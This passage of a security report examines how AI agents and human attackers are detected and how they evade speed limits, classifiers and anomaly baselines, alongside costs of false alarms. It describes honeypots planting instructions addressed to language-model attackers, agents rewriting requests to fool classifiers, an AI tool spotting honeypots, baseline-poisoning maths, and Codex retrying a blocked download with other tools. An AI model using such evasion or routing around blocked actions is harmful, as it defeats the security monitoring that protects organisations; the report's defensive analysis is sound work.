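All these scores come from classifiers trained on the same agents doing similar tasks. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training data and tested on it, the behavioural F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for flight booking. Some of these errors may come from mistaking one agent for another, which matters less if the goal is only to detect automation.

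Adding the browser features kept the score at 0.93 or above. But the agents ran in a few environments and the students used their own computers, so these features could identify the machine regardless of the task. The researchers warn that people and agents may share browser features in practice, though none did in their data.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found an even larger drop. Classifiers trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.41 or 0.50 on the other set, and those trained on one website scored at most 0.30 on the other. Training on both sets of tasks from a website raised the score back to between 0.71 and 0.81. A company could therefore build a useful classifier for its own site from varied examples, but it couldn't rely on one trained elsewhere.

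Changing the harness lowered the score even more, to between 0.10 and 0.21 with six models, which is about what guessing would give. Ruth could also change her agent's apparent identity by rewriting her request. In a test with four models, telling each to follow a fixed browsing procedure cut the score from 0.92 to 0.44, until the researchers retrained the classifier on sessions with the new instructions.

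The classifier cannot correctly name an agent that was missing from its training data, but it may still rate that agent's sessions as unfamiliar. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time and measuring how often the classifier rated a session from the missing model as less familiar than one from a known model. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right more than 60 per cent of the time for most models, and its best score was 84 per cent, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier knew it, but among the hardest to recognise as new, with scores of 38 to 47 per cent on three of the four sets.

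Neither of the other two studies tested agents missing from the training data. Kang and colleagues also did not test later versions of the same agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

### Timing the reply to a planted message

To study real attackers, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research put deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, called honeypots, on the internet at ten addresses. They placed messages addressed to a language model in the sign-in banner, some files and the output of common commands. In one message, they asked the model to run the meaningless command "cat8193" before continuing with its task.

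An ordinary attack script runs its prepared commands and ignores the message. A language model may obey it, but a curious person may too. The researchers therefore also measured how long the visitor took to respond, and treated a typical response time of about 1.7 seconds or less as a sign of an agent. Speed alone would have mislabeled millions of routine attacks as AI agents, because most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds.

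In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight passed the message test. The researchers describe two sessions. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. In the other, the visitor obeyed the message but often waited more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers think this visitor was probably a person, though it could have been a slow agent.

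The count has grown slowly. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an earlier report on the project, listed seven potential agents and one confirmed agent in 7,584,034 attempts. By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. "Confirmed" means the session passed both tests, not that anyone identified the attacker. The 14 potential agents are attempts rather than separate attackers, since they came from only seven network addresses.

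Eleven of the 14 obeyed the message but failed the timing test. They may have been people, or agents with slower models. The time limit came from tests with GPT-4o, and a model that reasons for 20 seconds before each command would always exceed it. The ChatGPT agent's long pauses in the browsing tests suggest that the timing test could miss real agents.

The honeypot also misses any agent that ignores the planted message or recognises the trap. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of Rouxii, an AI tool for security testing, which identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, and in 19 per cent when they did not. Palisade's servers ran a customised open-source honeypot. Palisade's three confirmed agents are therefore better evidence that such attacks existed by 2025 than of how common they were. The count also ends before the increase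 in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026.

### Is it authorised?

A classifier that always identified the right agent still would not reveal who had sent it, because Ruth and a thief can use the same product. A signed identity can help when an agent has one, but many websites still rely on the name a visitor gives.

That name can be false. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures from Cequence, a bot-protection vendor, that nobody outside the company appears to have checked. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a well-known consumer AI agent. The visits came from attackers testing stolen usernames and passwords, and all of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence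 counted across five industries that week.

Spread evenly over the week, the visits would come to about 41 a minute across the whole marketplace. That pace might show that the traffic was automated, but it was already labelled as coming from an AI agent. Its destination and constant failures distinguished it from genuine agent traffic. In Cequence's sample of genuine agent visits, 85 per cent involved only reading pages or comparing products.

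AI agents can also look like people. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Only Manus failed to get through, probably because it identifies itself.

Cequence described a similar case at a large telecoms company. In September 2026, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic labelled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser appeared. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, completed the extra security check, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

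A browser update exposed the agent's traffic. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98 per cent in roughly 48 hours. This suggests that one operator was updating a whole fleet of browsers in the cloud. The clue is the timing of the updates, not the speed of the agent's clicks. The pattern shows only in the combined traffic, because plenty of individual customers also update within two days. An employer that updates all its staff's laptops at once could produce the same pattern.

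Cequence rated more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the telecoms company let the traffic continue while monitoring it. The customers had probably given the agent access, since it could complete the extra security check. But passing the check doesn't prove consent, because Storm-2949 got through similar checks by persuading employees to approve the prompts.

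## How do attackers stay below the thresholds, and what does it cost them?

An attacker who expects a speed rule can work slowly, divide the work among several accounts, use an account that is supposed to be fast, imitate the account's owner, or gradually change what the engine treats as normal. All of these can work, but the attacker gives up time, access or freedom of action and leaves evidence that a different test can find.

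Defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the rule works. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, make this assumption because a security measure shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret. A known threshold is still useful because staying below it limits how much an attacker can take.

### A threshold as a cap on losses

Suppose a company keeps 30,000 files in an archive and raises an alarm when an account reads more than 50 of them in ten minutes. A script running at 400 files a minute would copy the whole archive in 75 minutes. A thief who stays within the limit can copy only 300 files an hour from each account, so he needs 100 hours with one stolen account or 10 hours with ten.

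The company then adds a second limit of 2,000 files a week for each account. At 300 files an hour, an account reaches this limit after about 6.7 hours and must stop until the following week. With one account, the thief needs 15 weekly batches and finishes just over 14 weeks after he starts. With ten, he takes 20,000 files in the first 6.7 hours and the other 10,000 at the start of the second week.

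If the thief has 100 accounts, each has to take only 300 files, and the weekly limit makes no difference. So the company adds a third limit of 5,000 files a week on reads from the archive across all accounts.

| Limits in force | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 50 files per ten minutes, per account | 100 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
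| The same, and 2,000 a week per account | Just over 14 weeks | Just over 1 week | 1 hour |
| The same, and 5,000 a week for all accounts together | Just over 14 weeks | Just over 5 weeks | Just over 5 weeks |

In general, if the thief has m accounts, each limit i allows Lᵢ files in a window of length wᵢ, and the shared limit allows S files in a window of length wₛ, then the most he can take in time T without an alarm is the smaller of

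m × (the lowest value of Lᵢ × ⌈T/wᵢ⌉) and S × ⌈T/wₛ⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Over a week, the ten-minute limit alone would allow one account 50,400 files, so the weekly limit is what protects the archive. Only the shared limit doesn't grow with m. The thief also has to share each account's allowance with its owner. If Ruth reads 200 files a week from the archive, he can take only 1,800 through her account.

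The limits cap the number of files a thief can copy only if someone acts on the alarm. If he ignores the limits and the company takes 16 minutes to respond, as in the earlier example, he can copy 6,400 files before he loses access. The limits also measure the number of files, not their value, so the dozens of secrets that Storm-2949 read from a key vault would fall under every limit in the table. The company can't simply lower the limits, because that would cause more false alarms, and Ruth's download of 400 invoices already exceeds the first limit.

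### Working slowly

A slow thief avoids a short window because the window forgets what he did an hour ago. He gives up time, and his total keeps growing. The earlier example had Ruth stealing five invoices a day on top of her usual 40, which gave a z-score of only 1.7. Over n days, the number of stolen files grows in proportion to n, but the random variation in her total grows only with the square root of n. The z-score of the total is therefore

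zₙ = z₁ × √n

After 20 working days, Ruth has taken 100 extra invoices, and the score is 7.6. This calculation assumes her days are independent and the engine has enough history to know her average accurately. In practice, one busy day often follows another, but a month's total still reveals a steady excess far better than any single day.

A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't add up the full amount taken in a theft that lasts 14 weeks. For this test, it only needs to keep one number per account per day, which takes up very little storage.

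Working slowly also gives the company more chances to find the thief by accident. He has to come back every week, and at any point Ruth might notice an unfamiliar sign-in or change her password for an unrelated reason.

### Spreading the work

An attacker can stay below per-account thresholds by splitting a theft equally among ten accounts, but must then obtain and maintain all ten. If each password theft has a 5 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that at least one of the ten is reported is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The accounts also tend to resemble one another in ways that unrelated people's accounts do not, because one person or program is directing them.

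Facebook built a system called SynchroTrap to look for this resemblance. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain that it treats two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a page or a network address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then compares each pair of accounts:

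similarity = matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions)

If two accounts each "like" ten pages in a week and eight of the likes match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts that are similar enough and groups the linked accounts. Facebook's security team acted only on groups of more than 200 accounts, because almost every account in groups that large turned out to be malicious.

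In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected random samples from five kinds of activity and confirmed at least 99 per cent of the accounts as malicious in each. Facebook had other detectors for three of the five, and those had missed between 76 and 98 per cent of the accounts. Many of those detectors looked for abrupt changes in an account's behaviour, so this is good evidence that accounts can look normal individually and still be detectable as a group. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

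About 64 per cent of the reviewed accounts that had installed malicious applications were real users' accounts that attackers had taken over, either through malware or by tricking the users.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the accounts acted together because it was cheaper. Attackers rent machines by the hour, pay people to maintain accounts, and sell to customers who want a certain number of likes by a certain date. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the actions over more time or more addresses, but would pay more and earn less.

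The study also claims that SynchroTrap limits an attacker's total activity however many accounts he has. This is mathematically true but not much use in practice, because the proof allows up to C(w, w/2) accounts to act on one object, where w is the number of matching windows in the period and C counts the ways of choosing half of them. With one-hour windows and a period of a week, w is 168 and the bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The real maximum may be far lower, but the proof doesn't show that, so the evidence for SynchroTrap comes from what it caught.

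The Register's *Hating on 'Like Farms'* (2015) reports on a study of 1,400 Facebook accounts by researchers in Australia, Britain and the United States. They considered SynchroTrap and an earlier Facebook tool, CopyCatch, not particularly effective against businesses that sell likes. Correlation is also slow. SynchroTrap took a few hours to process a day's data and about 15 hours to process a week's, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a short, aggressive burst. A speed rule catches such bursts, so the two methods work well together.

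A company would have to adapt the method, because ten stolen accounts are far fewer than 200, and Ruth's colleagues in finance have good reasons to open the same folders in the same hour. More specific similarities would be better evidence, such as several accounts signing in from one unfamiliar address, or dividing up an archive so that no two of them read the same file. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) suggests that a detector doesn't need to see an obviously harmful act. Its system identified accounts controlled by botnets, networks of hijacked computers, even when the accounts posted nothing malicious. The researchers tested it on a webmail service and four social networks.

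AI companies face the same problem with their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts so that other developers could train their models on Claude's answers. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic said that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. Spreading the work still left the common purpose visible. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign it attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a simultaneous change is much easier to notice across thousands of accounts than in one.

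### Using an account that is supposed to be fast

The company's backup program reads all 30,000 files every night, so the company probably has to exempt the backup account from its limits. If it does, a thief with that account's key can copy the whole archive in one night, without any of the delays in the table.

The attacker instead has to avoid varying what he does. As with the service principals described earlier, any change in the account's routine stands out, such as reads from another address or files sent to a new destination. Even if he only reads files, the archive's nightly total doubles.

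The evidence remains useful only if the exemption is narrow. Hopper's exemption for service accounts covered only about 30 combinations of account and machines. A company that exempts the backup account only when it runs on the backup server can still notice the same key in use elsewhere. If the company exempts every service account from every rule, those rules won't catch a thief who uses one. An AI agent with its own machine identity falls between these two cases, because it is fast and its legitimate work may change from day to day.

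### Imitating the owner

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied how an attacker can disguise harmful actions as normal ones, which they called a mimicry attack. They examined a detector called pH, which recorded the short sequences of requests that a program made to the operating system in normal use and treated any unfamiliar sequence as suspicious.

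The researchers took an existing attack that pH could detect and used a program to search for a version made up entirely of familiar sequences. After a few hours they found one. It produced no mismatches on a stricter detector of the same type, so a more sensitive alarm threshold would not have caught it.

But the disguise limited what the attack could do. Some of its original steps never appeared in the record of normal behaviour, so the researchers had to remove them. The attacker could no longer type commands freely and was limited to a list of actions chosen in advance. An attacker who only waits for a moment when his actions will look normal is limited too. Wagner and Soto point out that such a moment may never come, depending on how precise the record is.

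The researchers' experiment showed that the risk exists but not how large it is. They tested one attack on one program with one kind of detector, and did not run the finished version against a protected machine. They recommend keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and checking what each request refers to as well as its type. In Ruth's case, a thief could easily imitate "reads files during office hours" but would find it much harder to imitate "reads this month's invoices from her own suppliers", because the files the thief wants don't fit that description.

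Recent work shows that language-model agents can imitate human timing. This weakens any test based on pace or regularity, but it also slows the agent down. An agent that opens files one by one at Ruth's ordinary pace of six seconds each needs 50 hours to go through the archive. If it also keeps to six hours of reading a day, it needs more than eight working days and opens about 3,600 files a day, compared with her usual 40. To match her daily total as well, it would have to leave nearly all of the archive unopened.

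### Shifting the baseline

The remaining approach is for attackers to change what the detection engine counts as normal. The engine has to keep learning because people change jobs and companies grow, but it also learns from any hostile activity that doesn't trigger an alarm.

Suppose the engine accepts any month in which Ruth's daily average is no more than 20 per cent above the previous month's. An attacker who raises the average by the full 20 per cent every month can take it from 40 files a day to 357 in a year (40 × 1.2¹²). With 20 working days a month, the extra reads add up to about 28,400 files, nearly the whole archive. The engine would accept every month, but the theft takes a year, and a comparison with the original average would reveal it in the second month.

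How hard this is depends on how the engine forgets. Kloft and Laskov analysed a simple detector that averages past observations and accepts anything within a certain distance, r, of that average. Let n be the number of observations in the original baseline, i the number the attacker adds, and D the distance he moves the average, measured in multiples of r. If the engine keeps its entire history, then

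D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it keeps only a fixed number of observations and discards old ones as new ones arrive, the strongest attack achieves

D = i/n

With a baseline of 100 observations, moving the average by three times r takes at least 1,909 hostile observations if the engine keeps all its data, but only 300 if it discards old observations. Moving it by five times r takes 14,741 and 500, respectively. A baseline that covers only the past month, like the one Microsoft described, discards old observations. Keeping everything is much safer, but the engine then adapts so slowly that it may keep flagging Ruth long after she has moved to a busier job. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

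These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If he supplies only a share ν and the rest stays centred on the original average, he can never move it further than

D ≤ ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the data can move the average by about a twentieth of the distance r, however long he continues. To move it by the full distance, he needs half of the data.

This result favours peer groups over personal baselines. In a group of 20 similar accounts, Ruth's account supplies about 5 per cent of the data. In her personal baseline, a thief's reads count towards the same daily totals as her own, so he can influence every observation. If Ruth is the thief, she supplies all the data in that baseline.

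Experiments confirm that attackers can get past a detector by changing its baseline, though the experiments used network traffic rather than user accounts. Kloft and Laskov tried 20 kinds of attack on a detector trained on real web requests. An attacker who controlled all the new data had to replace at most 35 per cent of the baseline before the detector accepted the attack.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues used a week of meaningless extra traffic to make a network's normal variation look larger than it was. This raised the share of attacks flooding the network with data that the detector missed from 4 per cent to 24 per cent. When they built up the extra traffic gradually over three weeks, an approach they called "Boiling Frog", an attack had a 50 per cent chance of getting through. *Antidote* (Rubinstein,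 Nelson and colleagues, 2009) develops a defence for the same kind of detector.

Some detectors are harder to mislead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were more robust against gradual poisoning. That result may not carry over to offices, because a pump or a valve behaves much more regularly than an office worker like Ruth.

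Kloft and Laskov also analysed a safeguard based on false alarms, which increase as the attacker moves the average away from legitimate activity. When false alarms pass a set limit, the engine restores an earlier baseline and temporarily stops learning. For a count such as file reads, this works only if the engine also flags unusually low values. If Ruth's average has risen to 357 and the thief takes a week off, a rule that flags only increases would not raise an alarm when she reads her usual 40 files. A simpler check is for a manager to review any large change in a baseline and ask whether Ruth's job has changed enough to explain it.

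### Does AI make patience free?

Vendors often claim that AI makes evasion easier. Ashley D'Andrea of Keeper Security, which sells access-management software, writes in The Hacker News that attackers use AI to keep their activity within set limits, spread it over longer periods and mimic human behaviour. The article gives no data or cases to show how often this happens.

An AI agent can plausibly carry out a patient attack without a person supervising it. The hijackers Google studied spent only about three minutes on each mailbox because their working time was limited, whereas an agent can watch a mailbox for months without a salary. Simple scripts could always wait for free too, but an agent can also decide which files are worth taking and adjust when something changes during the wait.

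AI doesn't stop a stolen credential from losing its value. Suppose the thief with one account takes his 2,000 files at the start of each week, and there is a chance q that the company revokes his access before the next. The number of files he can expect to take in 15 weekly batches is

2,000 × (1 − (1 − q)¹⁵) / q

| Chance of losing access each week | Files he can expect to take |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 28,000 |
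| 10 per cent | 15,900 |
| 50 per cent | 4,000 |

Even if the archive were endless, the attacker could expect to get no more than 2,000/q files, where 2,000 is the weekly limit and q is the weekly risk of losing access. At a 10 per cent risk, that is 20,000 files. Using software that can wait longer doesn't raise this maximum. The company controls both the limit and q, which depends on how quickly it changes or cancels credentials.

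An attacker who can replace lost accounts avoids part of this burden. Anthropic found that the resellers' networks opened new accounts as soon as it banned old ones. But anyone can try to register with a public AI service, whereas an attacker at Ruth's company must steal each replacement account from a fixed number of employees. AI may make those thefts easier, for instance by writing more convincing phishing messages. If it does, the shared limit on the archive becomes more important than the limit on each account.

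Acting slowly helps an attacker most when nobody is likely to revoke their access, as with an insider who stays in her job. A forgotten service key that never expires gives an outsider much the same advantage. An agent could use the key for years, too slowly for checks over a short time window to detect.

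## What do false alarms cost?

Lowering speed limits forces a thief who wants to avoid detection to work more slowly, but it also flags more people who are only doing their jobs. Hostile activity is so rare that even an accurate rule raises far more false alarms than true ones, and every alarm takes up someone's time or interrupts someone's work.

### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of alarms that point to something hostile, depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. The detection rate d is the chance that hostile activity raises an alarm. The false alarm rate f is the chance that legitimate activity raises one, and the base rate b is the share of all activity that is hostile. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, combined them using Bayes' rule:

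precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The fraction is the share of activity that raises a true alarm divided by the share that raises any alarm.

Suppose Ruth's company has 10,000 accounts and a thief uses one of them on a given day, so that one of the day's 10,000 account-days is hostile. Its speed rule catches 90 per cent of hostile account-days and flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones. On average, the rule raises 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones that day, so its precision is about 0.9 per cent. Analysts must work through about 112 alarms for each thief they find.

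Catching every thief would raise the precision only to 1 per cent. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent (0.9/9,999), or less than one false alarm a day across the whole company.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. He also modelled a small computer site with two hostile events a day among 100,000. Even if the detector catches both, one false alarm a day lowers the precision to 66 per cent, and 100 lower it to about 2 per cent. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations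 Centers* (2026) still lists the problem as a primary driver of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that too many alarms cause.

The precision a detector achieves in an experiment can therefore be misleading. In the masquerade experiment described earlier, the Uniqueness method had a precision of 58 per cent, because masqueraders produced almost 5 per cent of the test data. If masqueraders had produced one block in 10,000, the same error rates would have given a precision of 0.3 per cent. The manual hijackings that Google studied were rarer still, at about nine a day per million active users. At that base rate, the speed rule at Ruth's company would have a precision of 0.08 per cent.

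The 1 per cent false alarm rate in these examples is for a whole day, so an engine that tests Ruth every minute needs a much lower rate per test.

### What sets off a speed rule

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, where staff review an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21. The 99 per cent in the title is one analyst's estimate. Interviewees attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers" rather than to mistakes by the tool. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what it was looking for, but the activity has a legitimate purpose.

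A speed rule is especially prone to benign triggers because legitimate scripts like Ruth's really are faster than a person, so measuring their speed more accurately won't remove the alarms.

| Innocent cause | What the software may see |
|---|---|
| Scripts and bulk edits | Hundreds of similar changes within seconds of one click or command |
| Backup and synchronisation | Long bursts of file reads, often at a fixed hour or when a laptop reconnects |
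| Password managers | A sign-in form that fills up within milliseconds |
| Assistive technology | A whole dictated sentence at once, or several clicks from one press of a switch |
| Shared accounts | Several sessions at the same time, and activity through the night as shifts change |
| AI agents used with permission | Bursts of varied requests, each depending on the result of the last |

Password managers and assistive technology mainly set off false alarms in rules that time keystrokes and clicks. Where a company uses such rules, they will repeatedly flag the same people, including disabled staff who can't easily change how they work.

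Analysts often lack the fact that would explain an alarm. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a huge rise in a type of network traffic that his team didn't normally see. Even the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain it at first. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

### AI agents at work

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which behavioural rules AI coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, triggered on Windows computers running the company's security software over seven days in June 2026. It counts affected machines rather than alarms. Among hits on rules that block an action, 56.2 per cent involved access to credentials and 28.8 per cent involved running suspicious programs or commands. Among hits on rules that only record an action, 38.5 per cent involved behaviour that resembled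 evading detection, and 34.0 per cent involved behaviour that resembled an intruder's communications with an outside server.

Sophos published percentages but no totals, so the shares for the blocking rules could come from 73 machines or many thousands. The shares show which kinds of rule agents trigger, but not how often agents trigger them or what share of all alarms agents cause.

None of the rules Sophos describes measures speed, but one of its examples includes times. Codex tried to download Python from its official website, using a Windows tool that attackers also use. The security software blocked the command, and a second later Codex tried a variation. Ten minutes after that it tried several more, and within three seconds it had switched to a different tool. Typing the 65 characters before the web address in the new command would take 6.5 seconds at 120 words a minute.

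According to Sophos, this readiness to try another method once distinguished an active intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now show it routinely. The fast corrections that Microsoft treats as a sign of an AI agent are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent is hostile.

Some of these alarms were still useful. In one case, Claude Code used an add-on that decrypted credentials stored in a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, because the agent was automating a browser session, but also thinks blocking it was correct.

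Agents can reduce a speed rule's precision without doing anything wrong. If 500 people at Ruth's company use agents, and each agent trips the rule one day in five, the agents add 100 false alarms a day. Precision then falls from 0.9 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

### Analysts' time and attention

SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, estimates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alarms a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each alarm. At the same pace, the 101 alarms at Ruth's company would take about 17 hours a day, or two analysts working full-time.

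Ten minutes may not be enough to investigate an alarm. In a vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a thorough investigation took about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. At 75 minutes each, the 101 alarms would occupy about 16 analysts, who together would find slightly less than one thief a day.

Few teams could investigate every alarm by hand. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 115 million network alarms from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. If its nine security staff had split 24,000 alarms between them over an eight-hour day, they would have had about 11 seconds for each. The centre began handling some alarms automatically in 2020.

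Only 0.01 per cent of the alarms related to successful attacks, while 49 per cent were benign triggers and at least 27 per cent came from failed attacks. The network alarms also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period. Part of the centre's network is open to outside researchers, so a company with a closed network might see a different mix.

False alarms also wear down the people who read them. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their monitoring tools often produce false positives. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73 per cent of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64 per cent a year earlier. The surveys measure staff opinions and don't show how many attacks staff miss because of false alarms.

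In 2013, thieves stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target's new detection software raised an alarm about the thieves' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

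Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. At Ruth's company, 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

### Exceptions that outlast their reasons

An analyst who keeps seeing the same false alarm can add an exception to the detection rule, for example to ignore the backup account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of such decisions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when they applied to the collection's only rule for a particular attack technique.

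Many exceptions make a rule ignore programs with a certain name or location. An attacker without special permissions could abuse 64.1 per cent of these exceptions just by choosing the right file name.

The SigmaHQ rules examine one event at a time, so the study doesn't measure what happens to speed limits, but the incentives are similar. Adding an exception stops false alarms immediately, but before removing it, someone has to find out why it was added and whether that reason still applies.

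In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstruct an attack that benefited from this kind of habit. Systems that run AI models often install extra software packages while working. This happens thousands of times a day, and security teams had learned to ignore it. In this attack, one package was malicious, and within 86 seconds of its arrival the attacker had obtained credentials for two identities.

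Axelsson cites advice from a 1948 source that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are more used to false alarms. A thief who knows Ruth's company could likewise do his copying at the end of the quarter.

### When the engine blocks the wrong account

Ruth can keep working if an alarm only goes to an analyst, but if the engine suspends her account, she has to wait until someone restores it. If that takes an hour, the company would lose 100 hours of work a day to its 100 false alarms. Many of the suspensions would come at bad times, because people are most likely to exceed a limit when they are rushing to meet a deadline.

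Suspending a machine identity can stop a process that many people depend on. If the detection engine blocks the backup account during the nightly backup, the company has no copy of that day's work. If it blocks the account that sends payments, suppliers don't get paid. Outsiders may also be able to cause a suspension on purpose. If the engine counts failed sign-ins, anyone who knows a user's email address can lock that user out by guessing passwords quickly.

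Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools. In Lemon's survey, the share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16 to 13 per cent, and he suggests caution about false positives as a likely reason. But the survey had only about 300 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

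### Watching people who have done nothing wrong

To check an alarm, an analyst usually has to look at what Ruth opened and when, and may have to read the documents too. At 100 false alarms a day, analysts would examine about 23,000 legitimate account-days in a year of 230 working days, an average of more than two per account in the company.

Some measurements invade privacy more than others. Counting file reads uses logs that the company probably keeps anyway, while timing keystrokes requires software that monitors every keystroke. Typing rhythm may also hint at a health condition, and the security team would learn who uses assistive technology if it kept a list of staff who need exceptions for it.

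Employers need a legal justification for this monitoring, and the rules differ between countries. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful basis for processing personal data and limits the data to what is needed for the purpose. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A short suspension might not count, but dismissing someone because of a risk score could.

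In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had dismissed him after monitoring messages he sent from a work account. The court held that the Romanian courts should have examined, among other things, whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring beforehand and whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

These duties can conflict with detection. A company needs a long history of account activity to catch a slow theft, but the longer it keeps detailed records of its staff, the harder that is to justify. Keeping only a daily total for each account reduces the conflict.

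### Setting the limit by its cost

A company can choose its limit by estimating what each kind of error costs. For N account-days, the expected cost is

N × [(1 − b) × f × F + b × (1 − d × s) × M]

F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the loss from a theft that nobody stops, and s is the share of M that responding to a true alarm prevents. Lowering the limit raises both d and f. The formula leaves out the cost of handling true alarms because they are so rare.

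Suppose a theft costs Ruth's company £20,000 if nobody stops it. An analyst takes ten minutes to check an alarm, which costs £10, but usually arrives late and prevents only half of the loss. Automatic suspension prevents 90 per cent. A wrongful suspension costs £1,000 on average, because most waste an hour or two of someone's time but a few stop an important process. The last two columns show the total daily cost of each response.

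| Limit, files in ten minutes | False alarms a day | Thieves caught | Alert an analyst | Suspend the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 90% | £12,000 | £103,800 |
| 200 | 10 | 70% | £13,100 | £17,400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 40% | £16,010 | £13,800 |
| No rule | 0 | 0% | £20,000 | £20,000 |

The cheapest limit is 50 files if the engine alerts an analyst and 1,000 if it suspends the account. Suspending accounts at 50 files would cost five times as much as having no rule. If the engine alerts an analyst at 50 files and also suspends the account at 1,000, the daily cost falls to about £9,800.

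The reason for the difference is that each response needs a different precision to be worthwhile. A response pays for itself if

precision > F / (F + s × M)

This is 0.1 per cent for the analyst and 5.3 per cent for the suspension. An alarm with a precision of 0.9 per cent therefore justifies ten minutes of an analyst's time, but not locking Ruth out.

When the company considers lowering the limit, it should apply this test only to the alarms the change would add. Lowering the limit from 1,000 files to 200 adds 0.3 true alarms and nine false ones, so 3.2 per cent of the added alarms are true. That is high enough to alert an analyst but too low to justify a suspension.

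The cheapest limits depend heavily on the estimates. If each alarm takes an analyst 75 minutes instead of ten, and so costs £75, the cheapest limit for alerts rises from 50 files to 200. The loss M is particularly hard to estimate, because a few thefts do far more damage than the rest. If M were £200,000, the cheapest limit for suspensions would fall from 1,000 files to 200. Stricter limits therefore make sense for the most valuable data.

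The company can wait before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. More evidence can arrive during the wait, but a script that copies 400 files a minute will copy another 4,000 every ten minutes.

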